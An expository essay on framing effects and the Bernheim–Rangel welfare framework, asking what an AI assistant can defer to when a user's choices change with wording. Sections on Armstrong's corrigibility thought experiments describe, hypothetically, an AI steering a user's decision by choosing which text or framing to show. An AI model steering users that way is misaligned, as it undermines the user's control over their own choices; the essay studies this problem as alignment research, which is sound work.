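# Framing-invariant choices as a standard for what an AI assistant should defer to

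## Why is it hard to defer to choices that change with the framing?

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently from the same set of options, called the menu, because someone describes or arranges those options differently. A framing is a feature of the presentation that changes what people choose without changing what they would get. For example, a patient might consent to an operation if the surgeon quotes the survival rate but refuse if the surgeon quotes the death rate.

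If a person's choice depends on how a question is framed, anyone trying to do what that person would choose has no single answer to follow. Economists faced this problem when they tried to judge public policies by the choices of the people who would live under them. An AI assistant that is meant to defer to its user faces it too, and because the assistant also words the question, it can influence the choice it is supposed to defer to.

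### Revealed preference

Economists typically infer what people want from what they choose. Paul Samuelson set out this method, called revealed preference, in papers from 1938 and 1948. If a customer could have tea or coffee at the same price and takes tea, the economist infers that she ranks tea at least as high as coffee. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, point out that even a rational and fully informed person's choice reveals only that she ranks it at least as high as everything else on the menu, not how she ranks the other options. The economist fills in the ranking by watching her choose from other menus, which requires her choices to be consistent with one another.

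Part of the method's appeal is that economists don't have to decide how other people should live. Manski and Sheshinski cite John Stuart Mill's 1859 statement that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel him, and they report that paternalism became a mainstream concern of public economics only in the early 2000s.

Economists disagree about why a choice should count. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) distinguishes two interpretations. The first is that a person has objectives of her own and her choices are evidence of them. The second is that choice defines welfare, meaning how well off a person is, so calling x better for her than y just means that she chooses x when she can have either. Bernheim and Rangel adopt the second view, which Bernheim elsewhere traces to the origins of revealed preference. They write that choices arguably deserve weight "because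 they are choices, not because they reflect something else".

Either way, the economist must also assume that the menu alone determines the choice, so that the wording of the form, the order of the list and any pre-ticked box make no difference. If a person chooses x over y on Monday's form and y over x on Tuesday's because the presentation changed, an economist who wants to defer to her has two contradictory instructions.

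### The disease problem

The best-known demonstration that wording can change people's choices is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They gave questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. One group of 152 read that the United States was preparing for the outbreak of an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. 72 percent chose A and 28 percent chose B.

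A second group, of 155 people, read the same story with the programs worded differently. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. This time, 22 percent chose the certain outcome and 78 percent chose the gamble.

C is the same program as A, since saving 200 out of 600 means that 400 die, and D is the same as B. Changing only the wording cut support for the certain program from 72 percent to 22 percent. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Each student answered only one version, so the figures show a difference between groups but don't identify which individuals would have switched.

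Their explanation, prospect theory, is that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before. The word "saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so the outcomes look like gains. Saving 200 people is then worth more than a third of what saving 600 is worth, and the certain program looks better. The word "die" sets the reference point at no deaths, so the outcomes look like losses. Losing 400 people is then more than two thirds as bad as losing 600, and the gamble looks better. The full theory also replaces probabilities with weights that play down moderate and high ones, which they say contributes to both preferences.

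Some framing effects disappear once people see what their choices add up to. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to choose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000, and at the same time between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three percent chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. Only 3 percent chose the risky gain and the sure loss, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750. The second pair is plainly better, and all of another 86 people chose it when they saw the combined gambles. Anyone acting for the original respondents would know to go by the choice people make when the gambles are combined.

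The disease problem cannot be resolved that way. Tversky and Kahneman compare framings to viewpoints in a mountain range. If the peak that looks taller changes as a traveller moves, she knows that one of her impressions is wrong, because the peaks have true heights, even if she cannot measure them. Choices have no such objective standard. Tversky and Kahneman write that people would like their preferences not to depend on the framing, but normally do not know that another framing exists, and are often unsure how to resolve a conflict when they discover one. The modern theory of rational choice requires them to remove the inconsistency but does not specify how. An official who wanted to do what these students wanted would need something other than their choices to decide between the certain program and the gamble.

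### Who writes the question

Businesses have long known that wording affects people's choices. Tversky and Kahneman retell an example from the economist Richard Thaler. During a debate on whether consumers should bear some of the cost of processing credit-card purchases, the card industry's representatives asked that the price difference be called a cash discount rather than a card surcharge. People mind paying a surcharge more than forgoing a discount. Governments also frame options. Manski and Sheshinski describe how behavioral economists came to recommend that planners limit people's options or present them in ways that push people toward better choices.

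A shop or a government, however, usually settles on one presentation for many people about whom it knows little. Manski and Sheshinski report a result that shows how uncertain this can leave the outcome. Suppose a planner knows that treatment A would work for 60 percent of a population and treatment B for 40 percent, but does not know which people each would help or how well they choose. The success rate when people choose for themselves could be anywhere from zero, if everyone picks badly, to 100 percent, if everyone picks a treatment that works for them whenever there is one.

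An assistant talking with one user writes a new presentation of the options for that user, and no version is neutral, since some option has to come first and some number has to appear as a gain or a loss. If the assistant is capable enough, it may also predict how the user would reply to each version. To the extent that it can, a rule of deferring to the user's choice no longer restrains it, because it determines the choice when it picks the words. Selecting what a person sees because of the choice it will produce is steering, and an assistant could do this while following every instruction exactly. Even imperfect predictions give some of this power. A shopkeeper who knows only that the word "surcharge" puts most customers off has a weak form of it. How strongly present AI systems can influence people's choices is an empirical question.

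### Petrov's assistant

AI safety researchers encountered the problem while trying to define corrigibility, which Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) describes as "being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control". Armstrong imagines a valet whose ageing billionaire employer wants to look through the family photo albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews. The employer won't get through all the albums, so the valet can influence the will by choosing which ones to put on top. A decent valet would bring a representative selection or ask what criteria his employer has in mind.

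Armstrong then changes the story so that the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity, has only vague ideas of what makes a charity good, and asks the valet to teach him. Lessons about administrative costs, health or animals would all fit those ideas but could lead to different bequests. Armstrong argues that a list of forbidden tricks is little use here if an AI could bring anyone to any conclusion through an hour of gentle and pleasant conversation.

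Later the same year Armstrong reduced the difficulty to a choice between two texts. The user is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. In Armstrong's version, Petrov finds the attack pattern unlikely and has decided not to alert his superiors. His AI then asks whether he needs advice, and he decides to ask for documentation on malfunctions in computer detection. He has only a few minutes, and the AI can open with introductory text A or B. It can predict that after A he will warn his superiors, and perhaps set off a nuclear war, and that after B he will not warn them.

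The AI also cannot stay out of the decision. If it replies that it cannot answer, Petrov will issue the warning, because the exchange has disrupted his thinking. He would have kept to his first decision if the AI had never spoken, but it already has. The two texts may contain different facts, which would make this a case of selective information as much as of framing. Either way, the AI faces the same problem, because it can foresee the decision that each of its remaining options leads to.

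Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the AI should open with the text that does best on the features Petrov values in a text, whatever he then decides. Petrov cares whether a text's claims are true, whether it gets quickly to the point, and whether it engages his sympathies in a way he endorses. He does not rate a text by the conclusion it would lead him to, since if he already knew which conclusion he wanted, he would have no need to read. The AI may know what he will decide, as long as it doesn't use that knowledge to choose the text. Christiano added that Petrov may lean toward one action over the other, but he cares more about taking whichever action he would pick after thinking for a while.

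Armstrong answered that preferences about how to deliberate are no more likely to be consistent than preferences about outcomes, and are probably less so. Preferences about those preferences, he argued, are hardly defined except among a few philosophers. The AI would therefore have to choose among several defensible accounts of what Petrov wants from a text, knowing what outcome each would lead to, and impose its choice on him. He feared that if nobody monitors the outcome, it might drift at random, or some pressure hidden in the definition of a good text might push it in one direction. He thought it might be better to take the outcome into account openly. Christiano disagreed, pointing out that people often think a problem through without knowing the answer in advance, and that this does not make their thinking a random walk. He also saw no reason to call Petrov's views about accurate, useful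 and non-manipulative descriptions undefined.

Christiano's rule works when the features show which text is better. If text A is full of errors, the AI should open with B, and it doesn't need to forecast Petrov's behaviour to see that. Armstrong's objection has force when the features don't settle the choice, either because the texts are equally good or because one is more accurate, the other is clearer, and Petrov has never decided how to weigh accuracy against clarity. The disease problem suggests that such cases can be ordinary. "Two hundred people will be saved" and "400 people will die" are both true, and they are about equally short and clear. An assistant that considered only those features would have no reason to choose one sentence over the other, yet most people in Tversky and Kahneman's first group chose one program and most in the second chose the other.

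Wei Dai had argued similarly in the comments on *The limits of corrigibility* that when a user has only a vague idea of how he wants his values to change, the AI's tendencies largely determine the direction. Christiano agreed that this was a real problem but thought it much less urgent than getting an AI to try to help in the first place.

One reader of the Petrov case suggested that the AI should predict what Petrov would say if someone asked him, when nothing was urgent, what the AI should do in such a situation, and then do that. The AI would then be using its prediction to consult Petrov rather than to steer him. But his answer might still depend on how the imagined question was worded.

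### The proposal

An assistant could put many such questions and compare the answers. Probing means testing, by real questions or by prediction, what a person would choose under several framings. The proposal has three steps:

1. The assistant probes the user's choice from a menu across many framings.
2. Where the user would choose the same option under all of them, the assistant defers to that choice.
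3. Where the choices disagree, the assistant treats the matter as unsettled, and does not present the answer to any one framing as what the user wants.

The second and third steps adapt an idea from Bernheim and Rangel, who propose that the analyst respect a person's choices wherever they give clear guidance and accept the ambiguity that remains. Roughly, their formal version ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. They base this on their observation that people's choices show a good deal of coherence even when they violate the standard axioms. If choices conflicted everywhere, the rule would leave almost nothing to defer to.

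Bernheim and Rangel, however, had an economist or a government planner in mind. They took the record of choices as given, regardless of how the analyst obtained it, so the probing is not part of their theory. The probing relies on an assumption from Armstrong, that an AI can predict the user's choice after each thing it might do, but he used it to pose a problem and did not propose a test of this kind. Combining the two ideas in an assistant is a conjecture that belongs to neither literature, and nobody appears to have built an assistant that works this way.

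Suppose a health official facing the disease problem asks such an assistant for help. If she would pick the certain program under both wordings, and any others the assistant tries, the assistant defers to her. If she would pick the certain program when the wording is "saved" and the gamble when it is "die", the assistant is not allowed to choose one wording and then cite her answer as its authority. Petrov's AI has in effect already run this test, and its forecasts of his decision disagree. The proposal counts his decision as unsettled, but that does not tell the AI which text to open with, and he has only a few minutes.

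## How does the Bernheim–Rangel framework rank options when choices conflict?

In a 2007 summary of their framework, Bernheim and Rangel trace it to respect for freedom of choice, the principle that it is better to give a person what he would choose for himself than what someone else would choose for him. Most of the full theory, which they published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2009, works out what that principle still implies when a person would choose different things in different circumstances.

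### Choice situations and P*

The theory starts from a record of what a person would choose. Bernheim and Rangel write X for a menu of options and d for a framing, and they call the pair (X, d) a choice situation. C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose from X under framing d. The set usually contains one option, but it can contain several if she would be content with any of them. The rule C is called the choice correspondence.

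A framing here can be the wording of the options, a default, a number the person has just seen, or the time at which she chooses. The theory applies whether she weighs everything carefully or follows a rule of thumb. The analyst may exclude some choice situations from the evidence, which is called a refinement. The remaining situations must still include every finite menu under at least one framing.

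The unambiguous choice relation, P*, has a short definition. x stands above y if the person never chooses y, in any admitted choice situation, when x is available. In symbols:

x P* y if and only if y ∉ C(X, d) for every admitted (X, d) in which X contains both x and y.

If P* ranks neither x above y nor y above x, the two options are welfare-ambiguous. This means that the person is willing to choose x in at least one situation where both are available, and willing to choose y in at least one such situation.

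Suppose a patient can have surgery (A), radiotherapy (B) or no treatment (C). When her doctor quotes survival rates, she ranks A over B over C. When the doctor quotes death rates, she ranks B over A over C. Her choices are then as follows:

| Menu | Doctor quotes survival rates | Doctor quotes death rates |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B |
| A, B | A | B |
| A, C | A | A |
| B, C | B | B |

She never chooses C when she could have A or B, so A P* C and B P* C. She chooses A over B in some situations and B over A in others, so those two are welfare-ambiguous. Someone acting for her can rule out leaving her untreated, but can't tell from her choices which treatment she should have.

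If a person's choices never depend on the framing and satisfy the standard consistency axioms, P* is the same as ordinary revealed preference. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* approaches the ordinary ranking as the inconsistencies shrink. An economist who ignores small framing effects will therefore make only small errors about welfare.

### Why P* has no cycles

A circular ranking is no use to an adviser. If a ranks above b, b above c, and c above a, then every option the adviser could recommend has another ranked above it. A client who paid a little for each swap to a higher-ranked option would end up back at her original option with less money.

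P* cannot contain a cycle. Suppose it did, with x₁ P* x₂, x₂ P* x₃ and so on up to xₙ, and xₙ P* x₁. If all n options are on one menu, the person never chooses x₂, because x₁ is available, and never chooses x₃, because x₂ is available. The same is true of every other option, including x₁, because xₙ is available. She would therefore choose nothing from this menu under any framing, which is impossible because she must choose something.

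The proof assumes that the person always chooses something and that the evidence includes at least one choice from the menu that contains all the options in the supposed circle. Bernheim and Rangel's requirement that the evidence include every finite menu guarantees the second assumption.

In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, a person takes a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, c from {a, c}, and a from {a, b, c}, regardless of framing. She never takes b when a is available, so a P* b. She never takes c when b is available, so b P* c. But she takes c from {a, c} and a from {a, b, c}, so a and c are welfare-ambiguous. P* is therefore not transitive, because it ranks a above b and b above c but does not rank a above c.

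Without her choice from {a, b, c}, none of the remaining evidence shows her choosing a when c is available, so c P* a, which completes the cycle. An assistant that asked her only about pairs would get the same cycle. It could break the cycle by finding out what she chooses from all three, or by predicting that choice with a model that has proved reliable.

The same example shows that P* is stricter than the second step of the proposal, in which the assistant defers to a choice that is the same under every framing. This person chooses a from {a, b, c} under every framing, so an assistant that tested only framings of that menu would defer to a. But P* does not rank a above c, because it also depends on what she chooses when b is missing.

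P* has a weaker counterpart, R′, for cases where a person is willing to choose more than one option. x R′ y means that whenever both are available, she is willing to choose y only if she is also willing to choose x. A chain of R′ comparisons cannot form a cycle if at least one of them is also a P* comparison. The proof is nearly the same. If x₁ P* x₂, she never chooses x₂ from the menu of all the options in the chain. If x₂ R′ x₃, she would choose x₃ from that menu only if she would also choose x₂, so she never chooses x₃ either. Repeating this step around the cycle rules out every option, leaving her nothing to choose. An adviser can therefore use R′ for "no worse than" and P* for "better than" without contradiction.

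The P* link is essential because rankings based on R′ alone can form a circle. Suppose the person chooses from pairs as before, but would choose any of the three options when all are available. Then a R′ b holds and b R′ a does not, so a seems to rank above b. In the same way, b seems to rank above c, and c above a. P* avoids the circle by ranking none of them above another, since she is willing to choose each one from the full menu.

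### Choice with frames

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, independently developed a similar framework. They write A for a menu and f for a frame, meaning observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice. Their examples include the order of a list, a default, the amount of advertising and a deadline. The function c(A, f) gives the one option a person chooses from A under f. An observer who sees her choices but not the frames can record only the set of options she would choose from A under some frame.

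They also define a relation like P* that uses only menus of two. x ranks above y if a person picks x from {x, y} under every frame. This relation ranks at least as many pairs as P*, because fewer choices can contradict it, but it can rank options in a circle. This happens for the person choosing among a, b and c, because her choice from the full menu no longer counts. Salant and Rubinstein avoid the problem by focusing on people who, under any one frame, always pick the highest available option in some fixed ranking. Bernheim and Rangel assume much less about the person, but they need choices from larger menus.

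Salant and Rubinstein mainly wanted to know when a single ranking can summarize choices that depend on frames. They left the discussion of welfare to Bernheim and Rangel, and they have reservations about it. They argue that treating what a person chooses as what is good for her is a strong assumption, since choice and well-being are in principle independent.

### In what sense P* never overrules a choice

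An option x is a weak individual welfare optimum in a menu if P* ranks nothing in the menu above x. Bernheim and Rangel call it "weak" to distinguish it from a stricter notion that uses R′. Because P* has no cycles, every finite menu has at least one weak optimum.

Anything a person chooses from a menu in an admitted choice situation is a welfare optimum in that menu, because P* ranks one option above another only if she never chooses the lower one when both are available in an admitted situation. If the patient picks surgery after hearing survival rates, and the analyst admits that choice as evidence, nobody can use P* to argue that she would have been better off with radiotherapy. If the analyst excludes a choice situation, however, P* may rank another option above what she chose there.

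Under P*, a change of framing alone never counts as an improvement. If a user picks A from a menu under one framing and B from the same menu under another, both are optima and P* ranks neither above the other. An assistant therefore cannot defend a new wording by claiming that it leads her to a better option, unless it first gives a reason to disregard her choice under the old wording. It also does not count as a loss under P* if a salesperson's wording moves her from A to B.

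An option can be a welfare optimum in a menu even if the person would not choose it from that menu. In the example with a, b and c, she takes c from {a, c}, but a is also an optimum there, because she takes a over c when b is present. Bernheim and Rangel defend this with a case loosely based on an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper. A shopper takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavor, but leaves with nothing when there are thirty. One could argue that taking no jam is best for her, since that is what she chose from the large display, or that strawberry is best, since she picks it over each alternative when the decision is less overwhelming. Her choices are compatible with both views, so both options are optima.

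A case from Salant and Rubinstein tests this defense. In a good mood, a person ranks x over y over z, and in a bad mood she ranks them in reverse. Offered all three, she takes x or z and never y. But she takes y over x in a bad mood and y over z in a good mood, so P* ranks no pair and y is an optimum too. If moods count as framings, someone who goes by P* has no objection to giving her y, even though she would not pick it from the full menu in either mood.

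One could avoid this by counting as optimal only what a person would choose from the menu at hand. Bernheim and Rangel reply that an analyst often has to compare two options the person would not choose from that menu, such as an existing policy and a modest reform, and that knowing what she would choose does not show which of the two is better for her.

Other relations also avoid overruling choices. The simplest ranks nothing. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* is the most discerning of these relations, meaning that it includes every ranking that any of the others makes. Suppose one such relation, Q, ranks x above y. Then the person never chooses y when x is available, because otherwise one of her choices would be improvable under Q. This is the definition of x P* y, so P* also ranks x above y.

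In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) builds on this to show that only P* meets three requirements for a welfare ranking. The ranking must have no cycles, must place x above y whenever the person never chooses y with x available, and must not count any admitted choice as improvable. The second requirement makes the ranking include everything in P*, and the third, by the argument about Q, prevents it from including anything more.

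The third requirement has the most effect on which options can be ranked. Suppose the patient chose surgery under 99 framings and radiotherapy under one. P* does not rank surgery above radiotherapy, because a single admitted choice of radiotherapy blocks that ranking, however unusual the framing. Someone willing to disregard the exception could rank surgery higher.

### Framings in place of people

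P* treats framings much as the Pareto criterion treats people. Economists often use the Pareto criterion to judge outcomes for a group. It counts a change as a clear improvement only if the change makes everyone better off, and it does not rank the two outcomes if even one person would lose.

Bernheim and Rangel show that, under two conditions, x P* y holds exactly when x ranks above y under every framing. Every menu must appear in the evidence under every framing, and under each framing the person must choose as if she were maximizing a utility function, which gives her one consistent ranking for that framing. The patient meets both conditions. If x ranks above y under every framing, she never chooses y when x is available, so x P* y. Conversely, x P* y means that she never chooses y from the menu {x, y} under any framing, so x must rank higher under each one. P* is also transitive under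 these conditions, because if x ranks above y and y above z under every framing, then x ranks above z under every framing.

Economists had already used a similar criterion for people whose plans change over time. They treated the person on each date as a separate self and asked whether all the selves agreed. Bernheim and Rangel reach the same test for framing without claiming that a person contains several selves. Their result does not cover changing plans, which violate the first condition because nobody can choose today what to consume last year. Bernheim later wondered whether economists who give each self a vote have taken the metaphor too seriously.

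An anchor is an arbitrary number that influences what people will pay. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, a person chooses between combinations of two goods, in amounts y and z, as if she were maximizing u(y) + d·v(z). The anchor d can lie anywhere between a lowest and a highest value, and raising it makes the second good count for more. Because the total is linear in d, a combination that beats another under both the lowest and the highest anchor also beats it under every anchor in between. An assistant that knew which two framings were the extremes could therefore test only those two. This shortcut depends on the framings lying along a single scale, as anchors do in this model.

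When money is one of the options, P* produces a range. Bernheim describes a man with two football tickets whose lowest acceptable price varies with the framing but always falls between $50 and $60. He is better off keeping the tickets than selling them for less than $50, and better off selling them for more than $60. Between those prices, P* does not rank the two options. The range may still be enough for a decision, since an adviser considering an $80 offer does not need a more precise figure.

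The analogy is a weaker argument for giving every framing a veto. In a group, the veto protects each person from a change that would make her worse off, but a framing has no interests to protect. Letting one unusual wording block a ranking is therefore justified only if the person's choice under that wording deserves as much respect as her other choices.

### More evidence leaves fewer rankings

P* can only become less decisive about a given set of options as data accumulates, unlike most methods of measurement, which become more precise. It ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. A new choice situation can add a counterexample but cannot remove an existing one. So if an assistant finds x above y after trying ten framings, an eleventh may overturn the ranking, but if it finds x and y ambiguous after ten, no further framing can rank them.

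Salant and Rubinstein describe a buyer who gives each product a weight, multiplies it by the number of advertisements for that product, and picks the product with the highest total. She will choose any product from any menu if it is advertised enough. If all advertising campaigns count as admitted framings, P* therefore ranks no product above another, although some products need far less advertising than others to be chosen. P* would also rank no option above another if the admitted framings included every conversation with Armstrong's imagined AI, which could talk anyone into anything.

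In another case Bernheim and Rangel analyze, the framings are different ways of spreading a decision over time. A person biased toward the present might value any reward after today at 95 percent of its worth, however distant it is. If she must make a binding choice now between a reward worth 25 today and one worth 100 in thirty days, she waits for the 100, which she values at 95.

Suppose instead that she can wait one day at a time, and each day someone offers her a smaller immediate reward. On the day before the 100 is due, she will accept anything above 95. A day earlier she foresees this, and since 95 tomorrow is worth 90.25 to her now, she will accept anything above 90.25. Repeating the calculation back through all thirty days shows that on the first day she will accept anything above about 21.5. She therefore takes the 25, although she could have had the 100 by refusing every offer.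 The two rewards are welfare-ambiguous. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that if all such sequences are admitted, P* may be informative about procrastination over a few days but not about saving for retirement.

Bernheim and Rangel accept that people may choose so inconsistently across all conceivable situations that their choices are nearly useless as a guide. An analyst then has to exclude some situations, such as those that confuse or manipulate the person, and explain why.

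A person cannot settle the conflict by telling the analyst which of her choices should count, because Bernheim and Rangel treat her answer as one more choice in one more choice situation. Her answer would restore a ranking only if the analyst discarded the choice she rejected, which means trusting her answer more than her original choice. The analyst could ask whether she wants that too, but would then have to decide whether to trust that reply, and her replies may conflict with one another.

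Timing adds another difficulty. Suppose she plans on Monday to have a salad on Tuesday, but on Tuesday she orders a burger. If someone asks her on Monday which choice should count, she is answering a day ahead, just as she was when she made the plan. Her answer therefore cannot show whether she judges what she wants better in advance or in the moment.

### Why choice, and what Bernheim changed

Bernheim and Rangel define welfare directly in terms of choice, whereas many behavioral economists suppose that a person has true preferences, which some of her choices express and others distort. Economists who separate what a person chooses from what truly benefits her must either make paternalistic judgments or find another way to measure her well-being, and Bernheim and Rangel note doubts about whether anyone can do so. They add that preferences inferred from choices only restate those choices,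 so inferring preferences cannot settle a conflict among the choices.

The framework can fail to rank two options even when a person prefers one of them, as an example from Salant and Rubinstein shows. A shopper looks at the most visible products on a shelf and buys the one she likes best among them. The framing is the number of products she has the patience to consider. If she likes a better than b but b is more visible, she buys b when she considers only one product and a when she considers both. P* therefore ranks a above b only when a is both better liked and more visible. Visibility plays the same part in the ranking as taste, although only taste expresses her preferences.

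Salant and Rubinstein conclude that economists often need to study how the frame produced the choice. Bernheim urges caution with a similar example. One economist observes that people pick the most noticeable option among those they like well enough. Another thinks the first has confused liking with noticeability, and that people pick what they like best among the options that are noticeable enough. Both theories predict the same choices but have different implications for welfare. Bernheim thinks economists should not choose between them without evidence about how people decide. The ambiguity therefore remains unless there is good evidence that the shopper overlooked a product, in which case the analyst can exclude that purchase and P* may rank more pairs.

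In 2016, Bernheim kept P* but changed his argument for it. In his earlier work, choices could deserve weight simply because they were choices, but he now argued that they deserve it because they express the person's judgment about her own well-being. He holds that each of us is the best judge of the outcomes we care about for their own sake, and of the means to those outcomes, provided we understand what the means lead to. He also holds that when we choose, we try to pick what we judge best for us.

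Someone who picks a yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas has not shown that she prefers the pears inside. Bernheim therefore has the analyst first identify the choices that deserve deference and then apply P* to them. The 2009 theory already allowed analysts to exclude choice situations, but Bernheim now explains why misinformed choices deserve less deference.

Bernheim also took a firmer position on true preferences. The earlier theory did not need them, and in 2016 he called them a fiction that may still be useful in models of behavior. He describes being troubled by a financial setback, pleased with a professional success, worried about a relative and irritated by a mosquito bite, all at once, without any overall sense of how well he is doing. He combines these feelings into a single verdict only when he has to choose or when someone asks, and the weight he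 gives each may depend on what the situation brings to mind, so two conflicting choices can both be sound judgments.

Bernheim gives choices more weight than other judgments, such as answers to surveys about happiness, because a person who chooses weighs everything to select what is best for her, which is also what someone selecting on her behalf is trying to do. A person answering a survey weighs things to answer a question, and may leave out something that matters to the choice. Bernheim would still use survey answers to predict what people would choose when nobody can observe an informed choice.

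On this view, a user who picks surgery under one wording and radiotherapy under another may have had no settled preference until someone asked, and each wording may have led her to form a different one. So an assistant that sees her choices conflict has not necessarily measured a single preference badly.

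## What counts as a framing, and which framings may be discarded?

Under P*, a single choice admitted as evidence can block a ranking, so the result depends heavily on decisions the analyst makes before applying it. She has to decide which features of a situation belong to the framing and which belong to the options, because picking different things from different menus is not a conflict. She may also exclude some choices from the evidence. An assistant that probed its user would face both decisions, often about presentations it had written itself.

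### Framings and options

In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) count a feature of a choice as a framing only if it leaves the person's preference between the options unchanged, a condition they call frame separability. By preference they mean how well each option serves her objectives, whatever those are. They explain that if someone chooses hot chocolate over ice cream in winter and ice cream over hot chocolate in summer, the season is not a framing, because it changes which of the two she prefers.

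A framing in this sense can change a person's choice without confusing her. If one option requires an extra form, and a busy person picks the other to avoid the paperwork, the form is a framing as long as it does not affect which option she would rather end up with.

Choices alone cannot show whether a feature meets this condition. An observer who knew nothing about weather would see only that the person chose differently in January and July, and might conclude that summer impairs people's judgment. The condition also assumes that she has a preference apart from her choices, and Bernheim doubts this assumption.

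Bernheim and Rangel suggest that features of the experience belong to the options, while features of the act of choosing belong to the framing. They draw this line by imagining a planner who chooses on someone's behalf. If he has to give her a red car or a green car, he can ask which she would choose, because the color is the same whoever chooses. But if "chosen by her on Monday" were part of the option, he could never provide it, because he would be the one choosing. If every feature belonged to the options, no option would ever appear in two situations, so a choice made in one situation could not guide a choice in another.

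Under this distinction, hunger can be a framing in one case and not in another. Bernheim and Rangel do not treat hunger at the moment of eating as a framing, because it affects the meal. But Bernheim describes a man, Norman, who orders lunch a week ahead and may choose a sandwich or a salad depending on whether he is asked at 1 pm, just after eating, or at 4 pm, when he is hungry. His hunger when he orders is a feature of the choosing, so it is a framing. The season would likewise be a framing for someone who orders drinks in July for a party in January.

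Bernheim acknowledges that analysts decide what counts as a framing partly for convenience. Having to turn down pasta might irritate a dieter. A salad from a menu with pasta would then be a different option for him from a salad on its own. If his town has only one restaurant, he never gets to choose between those two lunches, so a planner cannot learn from his choices which to bring him. Bernheim recommends assuming that people care about the conditions of choosing only to the extent that those conditions affect what they choose. An analyst can check this assumption by studying how a condition affects the choice or by asking people what they care about.

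Bernheim and Rangel define a menu of options by the objective information available to the person, so a new fact changes the menu, while presenting the same facts differently changes the framing.

### Hard cases for an assistant

The way an assistant presents a choice can change both the framing and the information the user receives. Suppose it pre-selects a contribution of 6 percent of salary on a user's pension form. The default is a framing if she leaves it alone because changing it is a nuisance, but she is reading it as advice if she leaves it because she thinks the assistant has worked out what suits her.

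If the assistant worked out the 6 percent default, the default gives her information, so her choice does not conflict with a different one she made on a blank form. But if the assistant then defers to her choice, it is deferring to its own recommendation. If the 6 percent came from her employer's template, she has learned nothing about what suits her and wrongly believes that the assistant worked it out. The assistant knows where the number came from but not how she interpreted it, so it can tell her the source and see whether her choice changes.

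The order of a list raises a similar problem. A user who sees ten hotels may assume that the best is at the top. The order is information if the assistant sorted them by her stated criteria, but if it sorted them alphabetically, she is mistaken. Order can also matter without any such belief. In studies that Bernheim cites, people tend to pick whatever comes first. She may have stopped reading after three hotels, in which case she chose from a shorter menu than the one on the screen. Bernheim suggests that eye-tracking or questions about the lower items could reveal whether she did. If she read and understood the whole list and still leaned toward the top, the order is a framing. The assistant can settle much of this without judging the hotels, by labeling the list as alphabetical and asking what she remembers of the last few entries.

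Suppose the assistant summarizes two medicines and leaves out that one of them would stop the user from driving. Adding this fact changes the information she has, so if she then switches to the other medicine, that is not a framing effect, and her earlier choice does not count against the later one. But every summary leaves something out. Evidence can establish whether an omitted fact is true, but the user decides whether it matters, and the assistant can only find out what she would decide by telling her the fact or predicting her reaction. By contrast, a summary that gives the survival rate without the death rate omits no information, because she can work out one from the other.

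A reminder can correct a belief or merely draw attention to a value. In one of Bernheim's examples, a student will pay $60 for a security that pays $100 if she passes a physics test. She recalls passing 70 percent of her science tests, but she actually passed 90 percent. Once someone reminds her of this, she will pay $80. Bernheim discards the $60 valuation because it was based on a faulty memory.

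A user is about to book a flight when her assistant reminds her that she once said she wanted to cut her emissions. If she already remembered this, she learns nothing about the flight or herself. The reminder only gives one of her aims more weight for the moment, so it is a framing, and her choices with and without it both count. The assistant could just as accurately have reminded her that she wants to see her family more often. But if she no longer wants to cut her emissions, the reminder misrepresents her, and only she can say whether that is the case.

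### Which choices are mistakes?

After separating framings from options, the analyst can consider whether to exclude any choices. Bernheim and Rangel's theory permits exclusions but needs a separate account of which ones are justified. The economist João Ferreira writes in *Which choices merit deference* that Bernheim and Rangel prefer to rely on evidence that people processed information badly, for example by using it incorrectly, not paying attention or forecasting naively.

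Bernheim's 2016 method excludes misinformed choices before applying P*, so it requires a definition of a mistake. Most studies implicitly define a mistake as a choice that goes against the person's true preferences, but this is circular if the analyst also infers those preferences from the choices that are not mistaken.

Bernheim develops his alternative from an example he used with Rangel in 2004. American visitors to the United Kingdom sometimes look left and step into the road while traffic approaches from the right. Someone who pulls a visitor out of the path of a bus can expect thanks, not an objection that they overrode the visitor's preferences. Bernheim wants to explain why stepping into the road is a mistake without calling it stupid or assuming that the analyst knows the visitor's goals.

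He gives two conditions for a choice to be a mistake. First, the person must have understood the options, or what they would lead to, in a way that is inconsistent with the information available to her, which he calls characterization failure. Second, the menu must include another option that she would choose over this one without the misunderstanding. The second condition is necessary because people can make the right choice for the wrong reason. The woman who picked the yellow box expecting bananas made no mistake if she would also have picked its pears over the apples in the red box.

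An analyst can look for misunderstandings by testing whether people grasp a concept that the decision depends on, studying what they tend to overlook or forget, or asking them factual questions about their options. What people say afterwards can also help, but regret alone doesn't show that they misunderstood. If the woman opens the yellow box and says she would have been happier with apples, she may have changed her mind, but if she says she had forgotten about the pears and would otherwise have taken the red box, she has identified a mistake.

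It is enough for the analyst to know that the woman forgot what was in the box and would have chosen differently had she remembered. The analyst does not need to explain the error fully or find out that she expected bananas.

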